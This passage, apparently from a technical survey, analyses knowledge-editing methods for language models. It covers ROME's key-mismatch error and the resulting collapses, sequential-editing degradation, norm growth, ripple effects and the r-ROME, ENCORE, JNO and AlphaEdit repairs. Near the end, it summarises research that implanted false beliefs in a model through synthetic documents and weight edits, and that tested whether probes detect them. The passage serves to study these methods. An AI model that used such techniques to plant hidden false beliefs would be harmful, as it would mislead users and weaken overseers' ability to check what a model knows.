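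In the earlier two-entry example, C is diag(4, 1), the prefixed key is (1, 1) and C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1). Suppose the bare key is (1, −0.2). The denominator is then 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, and to raise the output by 1 the code computes

Δ = (0.25, 1) / 0.05 = (5, 20)

The output for the bare key rises by 5 − 4 = 1, as intended. However, the output for the prefixed key rises by 25, the output for (0, 1) rises by 20, and the preservation penalty is 500. Using the bare key throughout would give an update of about (0.86, −0.69), with a penalty of 3.4.

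Yang and colleagues measured the denominator in real edits. On GPT-2 XL, it averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused a collapse and 9.60 for 1,000 others. The corresponding averages were 0.04 and 12.78 on GPT-J, and 0.01 and 2.63 on Llama 2. Rescaling C changes these numbers, so only the comparison between them matters. The numerators were at most about twice as large in the collapse cases, so the small denominators account for most of the difference in update size.

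### Why the first token is different

The subject's prefixed and bare keys are usually similar, so the error is harmless for most facts. It matters when the subject is the first token, because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, and the first token has none before it. At ROME's layer in GPT-2 XL, the keys of different first tokens are nearly identical. Their average distance from their center is 0.58, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. A random prefix moves the subject out of the first position, so its prefixed key is very different from its bare key.

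Yang and colleagues found no such difference in the encoder of T5-3B, where the first token can also receive information from later ones. In GPT-2 XL, giving the first token the position code of the second lowered the average perplexity after collapse-causing edits from 19,878 to 1,398. This did not help in GPT-J or Llama 2, so the position code explains only part of the effect.

Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 avoid this problem because they automatically put a special token at the start of every text. When the researchers removed it, edits whose subject was the first word of the text made these models collapse too. Llama 2's own 21 cases of collapse remain unexplained. Their subjects end in a period, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and the same edits do not harm the other models.

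### What the repair achieves

Gupta and colleagues proposed a repair, r-ROME, that uses the prefixed key throughout. They also tried p-ROME, which uses the bare key instead. The table shows results for 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, made separately or in sequence.

| Edits | Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Original code | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
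| Separate | r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| Separate | p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 91.4 |
| In sequence | Original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| In sequence | r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| In sequence | p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

The repair makes little difference to the average separate edit, but it matters much more in a sequence, where one bad edit can ruin the edits before and after it. Even with the repair, damage still builds up gradually. With r-ROME, specificity was 80.6% for separate edits but only 59.5% at the end of the sequence, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines as edits accumulate.

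When Yang and colleagues applied the same repair to the edits that had caused collapses, perplexity stayed within three points of the original in all three models, but most of the edits failed. Efficacy was only 5.2% in GPT-2 XL, 30.6% in GPT-J and 18.7% in Llama 2. The edit changes the output for the prefixed key, while a test prompt that begins with the subject produces the unprefixed one. When the researchers put random text before the test prompts, efficacy rose to between 91% and 100%, although generalization was still only 17% to 33%.

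Many later studies, including Datta and colleagues' 2026 comparison of layers, use the corrected code. Results from the original code partly reflect its error, especially those for long sequences of edits on GPT-2 XL or GPT-J.

### Gradual and sudden losses in a sequence

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli reported one such result in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (January 2024), before anyone had found the error. They applied CounterFact edits one after another to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four random sets of 1,000 facts for ROME and never editing the same subject twice. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, while specificity slowly fell and the model lost some earlier edits. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly lost most of its earlier edits and its ability to do other tasks or take new edits.

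The researchers traced each sudden collapse to one edit. Making that edit on an unedited model caused the same collapse and moved the weights about 400 times as far as an ordinary edit. They considered such "disabling edits" a fundamental limitation of ROME, but the coding error explains them better.

Single edits that make the model collapse also explain when collapse occurs in a long sequence. If 85 of CounterFact's 21,919 edits each make GPT-J collapse, a random sequence reaches the first of them after an average of 258 edits. The chance of reaching at least one is about 32% within 100 edits and 98% within 1,000.

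MEMIT's collapse is harder to attribute to a single edit. In a sequence of 2,000 single edits to GPT-J, the collapse began after about 1,400, and the edits that triggered it did not cause a collapse when made first. Before that point, MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, although its new edits failed more often. GPT-J kept its scores on four language tasks for most of the sequence. GPT-2 XL got worse gradually and lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed.

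The *Butterfly Effect* experiments also included a hard sequence and an ordinary sequence of 107 edits each. The hard sequence contained every edit that had made at least one of the three models collapse, and the ordinary one came from the rest of CounterFact. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google.

| Editor and sequence | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
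|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 37 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| ROME, ordinary | 38 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT, ordinary | 100 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| ROME, hard | 119 billion | 54.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT, hard | 68,500 | 52.6% | 0% | 0.1% |

On ordinary edits, ROME did less damage than MEMIT, the opposite of the pattern on GPT-J. MEMIT also caused collapse on the hard sequence, so avoiding ROME's formula does not make these facts safe to edit one after another. MEMIT did not make GPT-2 XL collapse, but only 23 of its 107 edits to that model succeeded. Yang and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write more facts about common single-word subjects and kept 469 that made GPT-2 XL collapse under ROME. Making these edits in sequence severely damaged the model in nearly every combination of model and editor.

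### Loss of general ability

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B on eight tasks, including school mathematics, question answering, summarization and sentiment analysis. They used ROME, MEMIT, MEND and Knowledge Neurons to make edits from the zsRE dataset. With ROME, scores fluctuated and tended to fall within the first 20 edits to GPT-2 XL and the first 10 to LLaMA. MEMIT generally did more damage as its batches grew, in tests with up to 3,000 facts on GPT-2 XL. A single edit with Knowledge Neurons reduced every score to almost zero.

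It is unclear why ROME caused visible damage so soon here, when 107 ordinary edits barely damaged Llama 2 in the table above. The studies used different facts and tasks, and Yang and colleagues had removed every known collapse-causing edit from their ordinary sequence.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested longer sequences of single edits on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and other models. With most editors, the models kept their general ability for fewer than 20 edits, and with ROME it then declined quickly. With PMET, the variant of MEMIT that has separate attention and MLP targets, they kept it for hundreds of edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

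MEND also appeared to preserve ability well in these tests, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments it destroyed Llama 2 within 107 ordinary edits. The results evidently depend heavily on how researchers set up an editor. Li and colleagues also focused on ability rather than on whether the edits worked, and an editor that changed nothing would score perfectly on such a test.

Instruction-tuned models reportedly deteriorate more slowly than base models, and larger models reportedly resist ROME's damage better, though not MEMIT's. The evidence on size is weak because it comes from the Pythia models, which had 160 million to 12 billion parameters and little ability to lose. They never scored much above 25% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, or above about 5% on GSM8K.

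The safety results are also hard to interpret. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognize toxic statements, got somewhat worse after dozens of edits. With many editing methods, they then improved at around 100 edits. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model breaking down. Random guessing gets about half of ToxiGen's two-way questions right, so a score that moves toward 50% doesn't mean the model has become safer.

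These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, but sequential MEMIT edits also damage newer models, including OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 in the 2026 *Moir* experiments.

### Why C does not protect earlier edits

MEMIT computes C once, by running the original model on a sample of text, and reuses it for every batch. An edit changes what W returns for a subject's key, but not how often that key occurs in the sample. The next batch therefore protects the edited fact no more than any other fact about an equally rare subject.

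In the two-entry example, ROME's update (0.2, 0.8) raised the output for (1, 1) by 1, but also raised the output for (0, 1) by 0.8. Suppose a second edit restores the output for (0, 1). With the same C, the change with the smallest penalty is (0, −0.8), which also lowers the output for (1, 1) by 0.8, leaving only a fifth of the first edit. If the second edit also had to keep the output for (1, 1) unchanged, the change would be (0.8, −0.8). This would preserve the first edit in full, but raise the penalty from 0.64 to 3.2.

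Small changes to the model's outputs on unrelated text can also add up over many batches. Each batch starts from the current matrix and penalizes only the changes it makes, not the total distance from the original model. If 100 batches each move an unrelated output by 0.1 in the same direction, the output ends up 10 away from where it started. Because the penalty is squared, the 100 separate penalties add up to only 1, while a penalty on the total movement would be 100.

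C also becomes outdated, because edits to the lower critical layers change the keys that reach the higher critical layers. After enough edits, those keys may differ considerably from the keys in the sample.

Batch and sequential editing can give very different results even with the same model and dataset. Li and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3 8B in one MEMIT batch, and the overall score was 83.2. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, reports a score of 50.1, about what random choices would give, after 10,000 edits made in 100 batches. The experiments may differ in other ways, but this gap is much wider than the usual variation between studies. Some later editing methods store the keys of earlier edits and add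 them to the penalty.

### Larger changes and RECT

Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of general ability to excessive changes in the weights. They measured each weight's relative change, δ = |ΔW/W|, as they made ROME edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Edits | Entries that changed by more than 7.7% | Entries that changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
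| 15 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

To limit this damage, RECT keeps the entries of an update with the largest relative changes and sets the rest to zero. Suppose an update adds 0.1 to a weight of 1 and 0.09 to a weight of 9. The relative changes are 10% and 1%, so RECT might keep the first and drop the second, although the two additions are nearly the same size.

Keeping the top 40% preserved more than 94% of efficacy and generalization and improved specificity, but keeping only 20% could weaken the edits. In GPT-2 XL, RECT reduced the damage to summarization and question answering across 20 ROME edits, but was less successful for sentiment analysis. Gu and colleagues left longer sequences to future work.

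Dropping entries also weakens the update, which could explain part of the benefit. In the two-entry example, suppose both original weights are 4. RECT would then drop the smaller entry of ROME's update, changing it from (0.2, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). This delivers 80% of the edit with a preservation penalty of 0.64. Multiplying the whole update by 0.8 would also deliver 80% of the edit, with a penalty of only 0.51. Gu and colleagues compared RECT with keeping random entries and with another way of compressing the update, but they don't report a comparison with scaling the update down.

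### How growing matrices distort the residual stream

Small changes can add up to a large increase in the norm of the edited matrix. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured the matrix's L1 norm in GPT-2 XL during a sequence of zsRE edits. The norm grew by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%.

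Gupta and colleagues found even more growth in Llama-3 8B. They measured the Frobenius norm of the edited matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, MEMIT had increased the norms to more than ten times their original values, and AlphaEdit had about doubled them.

A larger matrix produces longer output vectors, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The researchers measured each attention or MLP output's length as a share of the total length of all such outputs. Layer 8's MLP contributed about 1% in the original model, 7% after the AlphaEdit edits and almost 40% after the MEMIT edits. With MEMIT, the five edited MLPs together contributed 85%.

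As the edited layers' output grows, it weakens the influence of all the other layers, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer and again before the final prediction. Suppose the other layers contribute a vector of length 10, and the edited layers add one of length 2 at right angles to it. After rescaling the sum to length 1, the other layers' part has length 0.98. If the edited layers' output becomes ten times as long, that part shrinks to 0.45, even though the other layers' output hasn't changed.

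Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" and describe it as a shortcut that helps edits succeed. But the norm would tend to grow anyway. Adding Δ gives

‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + 2 tr(WᵀΔ) + ‖Δ‖²

The middle term is close to zero if the change is unrelated to the original matrix, and the last term is always positive. The proposed remedy, which restricts this growth, raised MEMIT's efficacy on Llama-3 from 49.7% to 85.7%, further evidence that successful edits do not depend on the growth.

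### Early stopping and a penalty on the norm

Gupta and colleagues propose ENCORE, which combines two changes to MEMIT. One change stops the search for a target as soon as the new object is the most probable next token after every prefixed prompt. On Llama-3, this lowered the object's average probability after a MEMIT edit from 77% to 41%, closer to the 49% for facts the unedited model recalls. It also cut the time per edit from 8.7 to 3.3 seconds.

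The other adds a penalty μ‖Δ‖² on the size of the weight change, where μ is a new setting unrelated to the one in ROME's target search. The update becomes

Δ = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ + μI)⁻¹

Adding μI is equivalent to adding keys to the sample equally in every direction, so it protects directions that ordinary text rarely uses. For example, let C be diag(4, 0.01), with an edited key of (1, 1), a residual of 1 and λ = 1. Without the new penalty, MEMIT's update is about (0.002, 0.988), so the output for (0, 1) changes almost as much as the output for the edited key. With μ = 1, the update is about (0.09, 0.45). The output for (0, 1) then changes less than half as much, but the edit achieves only 54% of the intended change, down from 99%.

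The table shows overall scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 74.2 | 67.9 | 50.1 |
| With early stopping | 73.7 | 73.9 | 57.2 |
| With the norm penalty | 74.5 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 74.6 | 76.0 | 73.7 |

The norm penalty accounts for most of the improvement on Llama-3, but neither it nor early stopping helps much on GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues report that both Llama models kept their original performance on MMLU and five short language tasks, but they did not test mathematics or coding. Specificity on Llama-3 was still only 60.1% with both changes. Early stopping improved AlphaEdit's overall score on Llama-3 from 61.9 to 72.8, but the norm penalty was less useful for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT.

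Xu and colleagues instead shorten the target vector. They keep the entries with the largest product of value and gradient, then optimize only those again. With this change, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3 8B retained more than 70% of their general ability during sequential editing. They also cite a theoretical explanation based on the edited matrix's condition number, the ratio of the most to the least it can stretch a vector. If this ratio becomes too large, small differences in a key can cause large differences in the output.

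### Representation shattering

The size of a change does not show what knowledge it disrupts in the model. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this with an artificial set of facts that they could map completely. They arranged 2,048 entities in three different circular orders. For each order, eight relations identified the entities one to four steps away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts.

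The model's internal vectors for the entities formed rings that matched the circular orders. This let it combine relations and work out facts it had not seen directly. For example, it could infer that B was A's clockwise neighbor from the fact that A was B's counterclockwise neighbor. But using ROME to change one entity's neighbor also moved the vectors of many other entities, and sometimes the ring disappeared. The model then recalled other facts less accurately and reasoned less well. The damage was greater when the new neighbor was further around the circle from the old one.

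The researchers saw similar distortions when they edited facts about the days of the week in pretrained Llama models and in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. They also report preliminary results for tree-like knowledge, such as countries and their cities.

These experiments suggest how one edit could damage knowledge other than the edited fact, but they cannot show how much of the benchmark losses this mechanism explains. In the artificial task, every relation in a circle constrains the others, so changing one neighbor contradicts many facts. Changing a football player's position contradicts far fewer, so the circle task probably exaggerates the damage from a typical CounterFact edit.

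## Effects on facts related to the edited one

If an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model should also change related answers, such as which country the tower is in and whether it is a Seattle landmark, but not its height or architect. ROME and MEMIT have no way to distinguish these cases. The preservation term penalizes all changes in the layer's outputs, including those the new fact requires, and neither method has a step that works out what follows from an edit.

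### Several edits to one subject

MEMIT's rules for a batch allow any number of edits to one subject if the relations differ, although all these edits share a single key k. Suppose there are u of them, and their residuals average r̄. Then RKᵀ is u r̄kᵀ, KKᵀ is u kkᵀ, and the output for k changes by

Δk = u r̄ kᵀ(λC + u kkᵀ)⁻¹k

Δk = r̄ · uρ / (1 + uρ), where ρ = kᵀC⁻¹k / λ

When the penalty is weak, ρ is large and the fraction approaches 1, so the layer returns the average of the u targets, whichever fact the prompt is about. No matrix could satisfy all the edits, because a matrix returns only one output for each input.

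Averaging the residuals of several edits to the same subject weakens each edit. Suppose the residuals have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, and ρ is 1.1, the value for an average key in GPT-J. One layer then delivers 52% of the residual for a single edit, 34% of each residual for two edits to the same subject, and 9% for ten. Lowering λ cannot raise the share above 50% for two edits or 10% for ten.

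CounterFact hardly tests this, because it averages 1.1 records per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced S2RKE, a benchmark with 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects. Each subject has 3 to 13 records, 4.9 on average, and the records cover 43 relations. The researchers compared edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects, using GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, and repeated each test 30 times.

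ROME, MEMIT and PMET scored substantially lower when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and Knowledge Neurons scored about the same whether or not the edits shared a subject, but they were less effective to begin with, so their scores had less room to drop. In sequential editing, the drop occurred in earlier edits, and the first edit scored much lower if the last one was about the same subject. ROME's constraint makes this likely because each new edit replaces the value for the shared key, and the earlier fact is kept only if the new value happens to encode it too.

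In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) propose computing one target vector per subject instead of one per fact. Their method searches for the vector v that minimizes the sum of −log P_v(o_j | s, r_j) over all the subject's edits, then applies MEMIT's usual weight update. They tested it with 100 facts about one person, John Smith, and with the same relations and objects assigned to 100 different people. The table shows how many edits succeeded.

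| Model | MEMIT, 100 people | MEMIT, one person | MEMIT-Merge, one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with only two edits to John Smith and was below 50% with ten. The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 90% for MEMIT-Merge. That figure can only apply to batches smaller than 100, but few real updates would change 100 facts about one person. More seriously, MEMIT-Merge needs all of a subject's edits in the same batch, so it doesn't stop a later batch from overwriting an earlier one.

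In Dong and colleagues' experiments, edits to the same subject interfered with each other less when the prompt put the relation before the subject, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is", because the edits' keys were then more distinct.

### Edits that work in one direction

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that MEMIT must process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately. An edit that makes Cook the CEO of another company changes W's output for Cook's key. But the prompt "The CEO of Apple is" depends on Apple's key, and the preservation term discourages changes to the output for that key, so the model still answers "Tim Cook".

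Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, using edits such as making Paris the capital of England. They asked the edited model what the capital of England is and, separately, whether it is Paris. They kept only cases in which the unedited model gave the original answer, so that model scores zero on both reverse tests. The table shows their results for Llama-3 8B.

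| Method | Edited direction | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| MEMIT | 97.7% | 0.2% | 28.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| New fact and worked examples in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

The yes-or-no scores are weak evidence that the editing methods taught the model anything about the edited facts in the reverse direction, since random answers would score 50%. Most of the methods did not raise the probability of the desired reverse answer.

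Ordinary training has the same weakness. Earlier research found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer "A" when asked about B, a problem known as the reversal curse. In this test, fine-tuning scored only 0.3% on the reverse questions. The model scored higher when the fact was in the prompt, which shows that it can reverse a statement it is reading, even if it cannot reverse one that an editor has written into its weights.

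The obvious remedy is a second edit for the reversed fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for diffusion language models that installs keys from both sides of a statement. These models can fill in masked words in any order but still have trouble with reversed facts.

### Consequences and unrelated properties

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of related facts. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 2,000 edits that insert recent facts and 2,000 that insert false ones, half of those about popular subjects. They scored only successful edits, and only questions for which the model could already supply the other facts needed. The table shows average accuracy on GPT-2 XL, with examples from an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

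| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other properties of the subject, which should not change | Prince's mother | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Logical consequences | Nicholas Carminowe's sibling | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Indirect descriptions of the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% | 39.1% |

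The first row is the strongest evidence against the two methods. The model had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, and it got more than 60% of them wrong afterward. EVOKE's questions about Spike Hughes's profession showed the same kind of damage.

The other three rows concern answers that should change. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA 7B across the whole benchmark. The model gave its original answer in only 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%.

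Edits carried over to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince, with at least 86.8% accuracy for every model and method tested. Questions about an edit's logical consequences were harder for popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. It left the weights unchanged, so the model could still use all the other information they held about the subject.

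### Questions that combine several facts

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) used questions that require a chain of two to four facts. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. They edited up to four facts in each chain, asked every question in three wordings, and counted a question as correct if the model answered any of the wordings correctly.

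| GPT-J | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the question | Answers after writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The first column is 100% for the unedited model because Zhong and colleagues chose facts that GPT-J knew. After editing, the model could usually recall each fact separately, but it rarely combined them. Letting it write out the steps helped, especially with ROME, but the ROME-edited model was still only half as accurate as the unedited one. Zhong and colleagues' solution, MeLLo, stores the new facts outside the model without changing its weights. It splits each question into steps and checks every intermediate answer against the stored facts.

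The order of a transformer's layers may partly explain the problem. To say which country the world's tallest building is in, a model has to identify the Burj Khalifa and then look up its location. Suppose ROME writes a new location into layer 5, but the model does not identify the building until layer 10. By then the computation has already passed layer 5. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this on GPT-J by editing different layers, and also tried writing the same fact into six layers.

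| Layers edited | Accuracy when the edited fact comes first | Accuracy when it comes second | CounterFact specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The first two rows fit the explanation, since an early edit works better for the first step and a late edit for the second. He and colleagues attribute the improvement from six copies partly to the larger number of possible chains.

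However, six copies may also make the model answer almost any question with the new object. This would raise the score when the edited fact comes second, because the new object is then the correct final answer. When the edited fact comes first, the new object is only an intermediate step, and accuracy was lower than with a single edit to layer 5. That drop and the collapse in specificity both suggest the model is overusing the new object, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain in the last row comes from reasoning.

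### Editing the neighboring facts too

More recent work tries to specify which related facts should change and which should not. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, first measured how often existing editors get this right. On GPT-J, ROME updated 60.5% of the related facts that should have changed, and MEMIT 58.2%. Both also corrupted about 66% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

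Their method, JNO, lists related facts before it edits anything, using logical rules and prompts to a language model. For each fact that should change, it searches for a target v_i, and it runs all the searches together. The loss has three parts:

Σ_i −log P(o_i | v_i) + α Σ_i (1 + d_i)‖v_i − Wk_i‖² + β Σ_(i<j) s_ij‖v_i − v_j‖²

The first part rewards the new answers. The second penalizes large changes, especially when the edited key resembles the key of a fact that should stay the same. The similarity d_i is the largest absolute cosine between the edited key and any protected key, so the penalty doubles if they point in the same direction. The third part keeps targets close together when their keys are close, because one matrix can't easily return very different values for similar keys. The weight s_ij is larger for closer keys.

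JNO thus protects specific neighbors, which an average like C cannot do. If its search finds no good targets, it rejects the edit; otherwise, it updates the weights with AlphaEdit's projection. The table shows results for 839 edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits, applied sequentially in batches of ten on Llama-3 8B.

| Method | Edited fact | Logical consequences | Other properties of the subject |
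|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 55.7 |
| JNO without refusals | 98.9 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 |

JNO improved both kinds of related facts, so stronger or weaker edits alone don't explain its advantage. Refusing only 3.7% of the edits raised the score for logical consequences by 5.7 points. The scores include the refused edits, so some of the gain must have come from questions about other edits, which the refused edits would have damaged.

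Huang and colleagues also gave every method the neighboring facts to edit, so these scores do not mean that the models worked out the consequences themselves, and they are hard to compare with the scores from 2023. The approach depends on the quality of its lists of neighboring facts. In an audit of 200 RippleEdits requests, 92.5% of the lists had no errors or conflicts among the facts that the researchers checked, but no list can cover every consequence of an edit.

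### Whether the model believes the new fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether implanted facts affect a language model as beliefs affect a person. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, will set the oven to that temperature and defend the number in an argument. The 24 false claims they used ranged from a plausible news event to gravity following an inverse cube law, and each came with several paragraphs of supporting detail. They implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in most editing studies.

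In these experiments, Slocum and colleagues split each description into single-sentence facts and edited them directly into the weights with AlphaEdit. They compared this with stating the claim in a system prompt and with training on synthetic documents. For the training, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the claim as true. The researchers then fine-tuned the target model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

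In the first set of tests, the model had to use the claim in tasks that didn't ask about it directly. For the cake claim, the tasks were to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Models trained on documents or given the system prompt often used the false temperature. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three kinds of task. It often implanted one aspect of a claim but not a consistent set of beliefs.

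The researchers then challenged each model by telling it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. The models given claims through AlphaEdit or the system prompt abandoned them. The document-trained models usually kept theirs, except for some of the most absurd. A model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text about it.

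Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering also had almost no effect on the claims implanted by document training. Slocum and colleagues ran this test only on document-trained models, so it doesn't show how edited models respond to longer reasoning.

Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. Probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones classified most of the document-trained claims as true. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model to look for any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge, still detected all but the most plausible claims. So even document training does not always make a false claim look like ordinary knowledge inside the model.

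Document training used far more data than direct editing, about 20 million tokens per claim, but giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each fact did not consistently improve its results. Slocum and colleagues blame the format of the edits. A detailed claim doesn't fit easily into a short subject, relation and object, and a long sentence fills the subject's key with information about its context. Interference may also have contributed, because splitting one story into many facts is likely to produce several edits with the same subject.

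### What the methods promised

Some of these tests go beyond what Meng and colleagues claimed for ROME and MEMIT. They describe the facts MEMIT edits as directional and list symmetric relations among the things it does not cover. This excuses the failures on reversed questions, particularly since ordinary training fails on them too.

The same defense applies to most of the missing consequences. Neither method is presented as a way to infer other facts from a new one, and it is often unclear what would follow from a false fact. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues wrote long descriptions of each claim partly to settle such questions. They also tested a different editor on claims far more complex than a fact triple, so their results provide little evidence about whether ROME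 and MEMIT work as described.

Interference between edits to the same subject is harder to excuse, because MEMIT's rules allow a batch to contain several such edits. The defense also doesn't cover damage to the subject's other properties. A user who changes where Prince's sibling was born has not asked the model to forget Prince's mother, and ROME's search includes a penalty meant to prevent such damage.

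Failing to update related facts, even when excusable, can make an editor unsuitable for replacing obsolete information, which was MEMIT's purpose. After an election, a model is only partly up to date if it names the new prime minister but still gives the old one's spouse when asked who the prime minister is married to.

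## Later replacements for the preservation term

MEMIT's preservation term makes each edit less complete in order to keep old outputs close to what they were. Several later editing methods replace this term, either by ruling out some changes altogether or by measuring the expected damage differently. The best-known, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), uses a projection to remove the part of every update that would respond to common keys. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, and many later studies use the method as a baseline.

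### AlphaEdit's projection

An eigenvector of C is a direction in the space of keys, and its eigenvalue is the average squared length of the sampled keys along that direction. AlphaEdit uses them as follows:

1. Compute C from the usual Wikipedia sample and find its eigenvectors.
2. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above a threshold τ, which Fang and colleagues set to 0.01.
3. Make the remaining eigenvectors the columns of a matrix U, and compute P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a key by P keeps the part along the remaining directions and removes the rest.
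4. Allow only updates of the form ΔP, which respond only to the part of a key that P keeps.

If the discarded directions covered everything in the sampled keys, ΔPk_i would be zero for each of them and no sampled output would change. The remaining directions would then be the null space of C, which is why the paper calls this null-space editing. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so they need a threshold. The guarantee then becomes weaker. For any update restricted to the remaining directions,

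tr(ΔCΔᵀ) ≤ τ‖Δ‖²

The left side is the old preservation term. With τ = 0.01, an update of norm 10 could still move the sampled outputs by a root-mean-square distance of 1, so the projection protects old outputs only while the update stays small.

AlphaEdit drops the preservation term and minimizes

‖ΔK − R‖² + μ‖Δ‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖²

over the updates that the projection allows. The second term penalizes the size of the update, with μ set to 1. The third protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of K_p. The solution is

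Δ = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + μI)⁻¹

C appears in this formula only through P. Suppose C is diag(4, 0.005) and the edit should raise the output for the key (1, 1) by 1. Only the first eigenvalue is above the threshold, so P is diag(0, 1). With no earlier edits and μ = 1, the update is (0, 0.5). The output for (1, 0) does not change, while the outputs for (1, 1) and (0, 1) both rise by 0.5.

MEMIT with λ = 1 would also have barely changed the first entry, with an update of about (0.001, 0.994). The two methods differ more in how they treat rare directions. MEMIT penalizes a change less the rarer its direction is, whereas AlphaEdit penalizes changes equally in every direction it keeps.

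### Storing the keys of earlier edits

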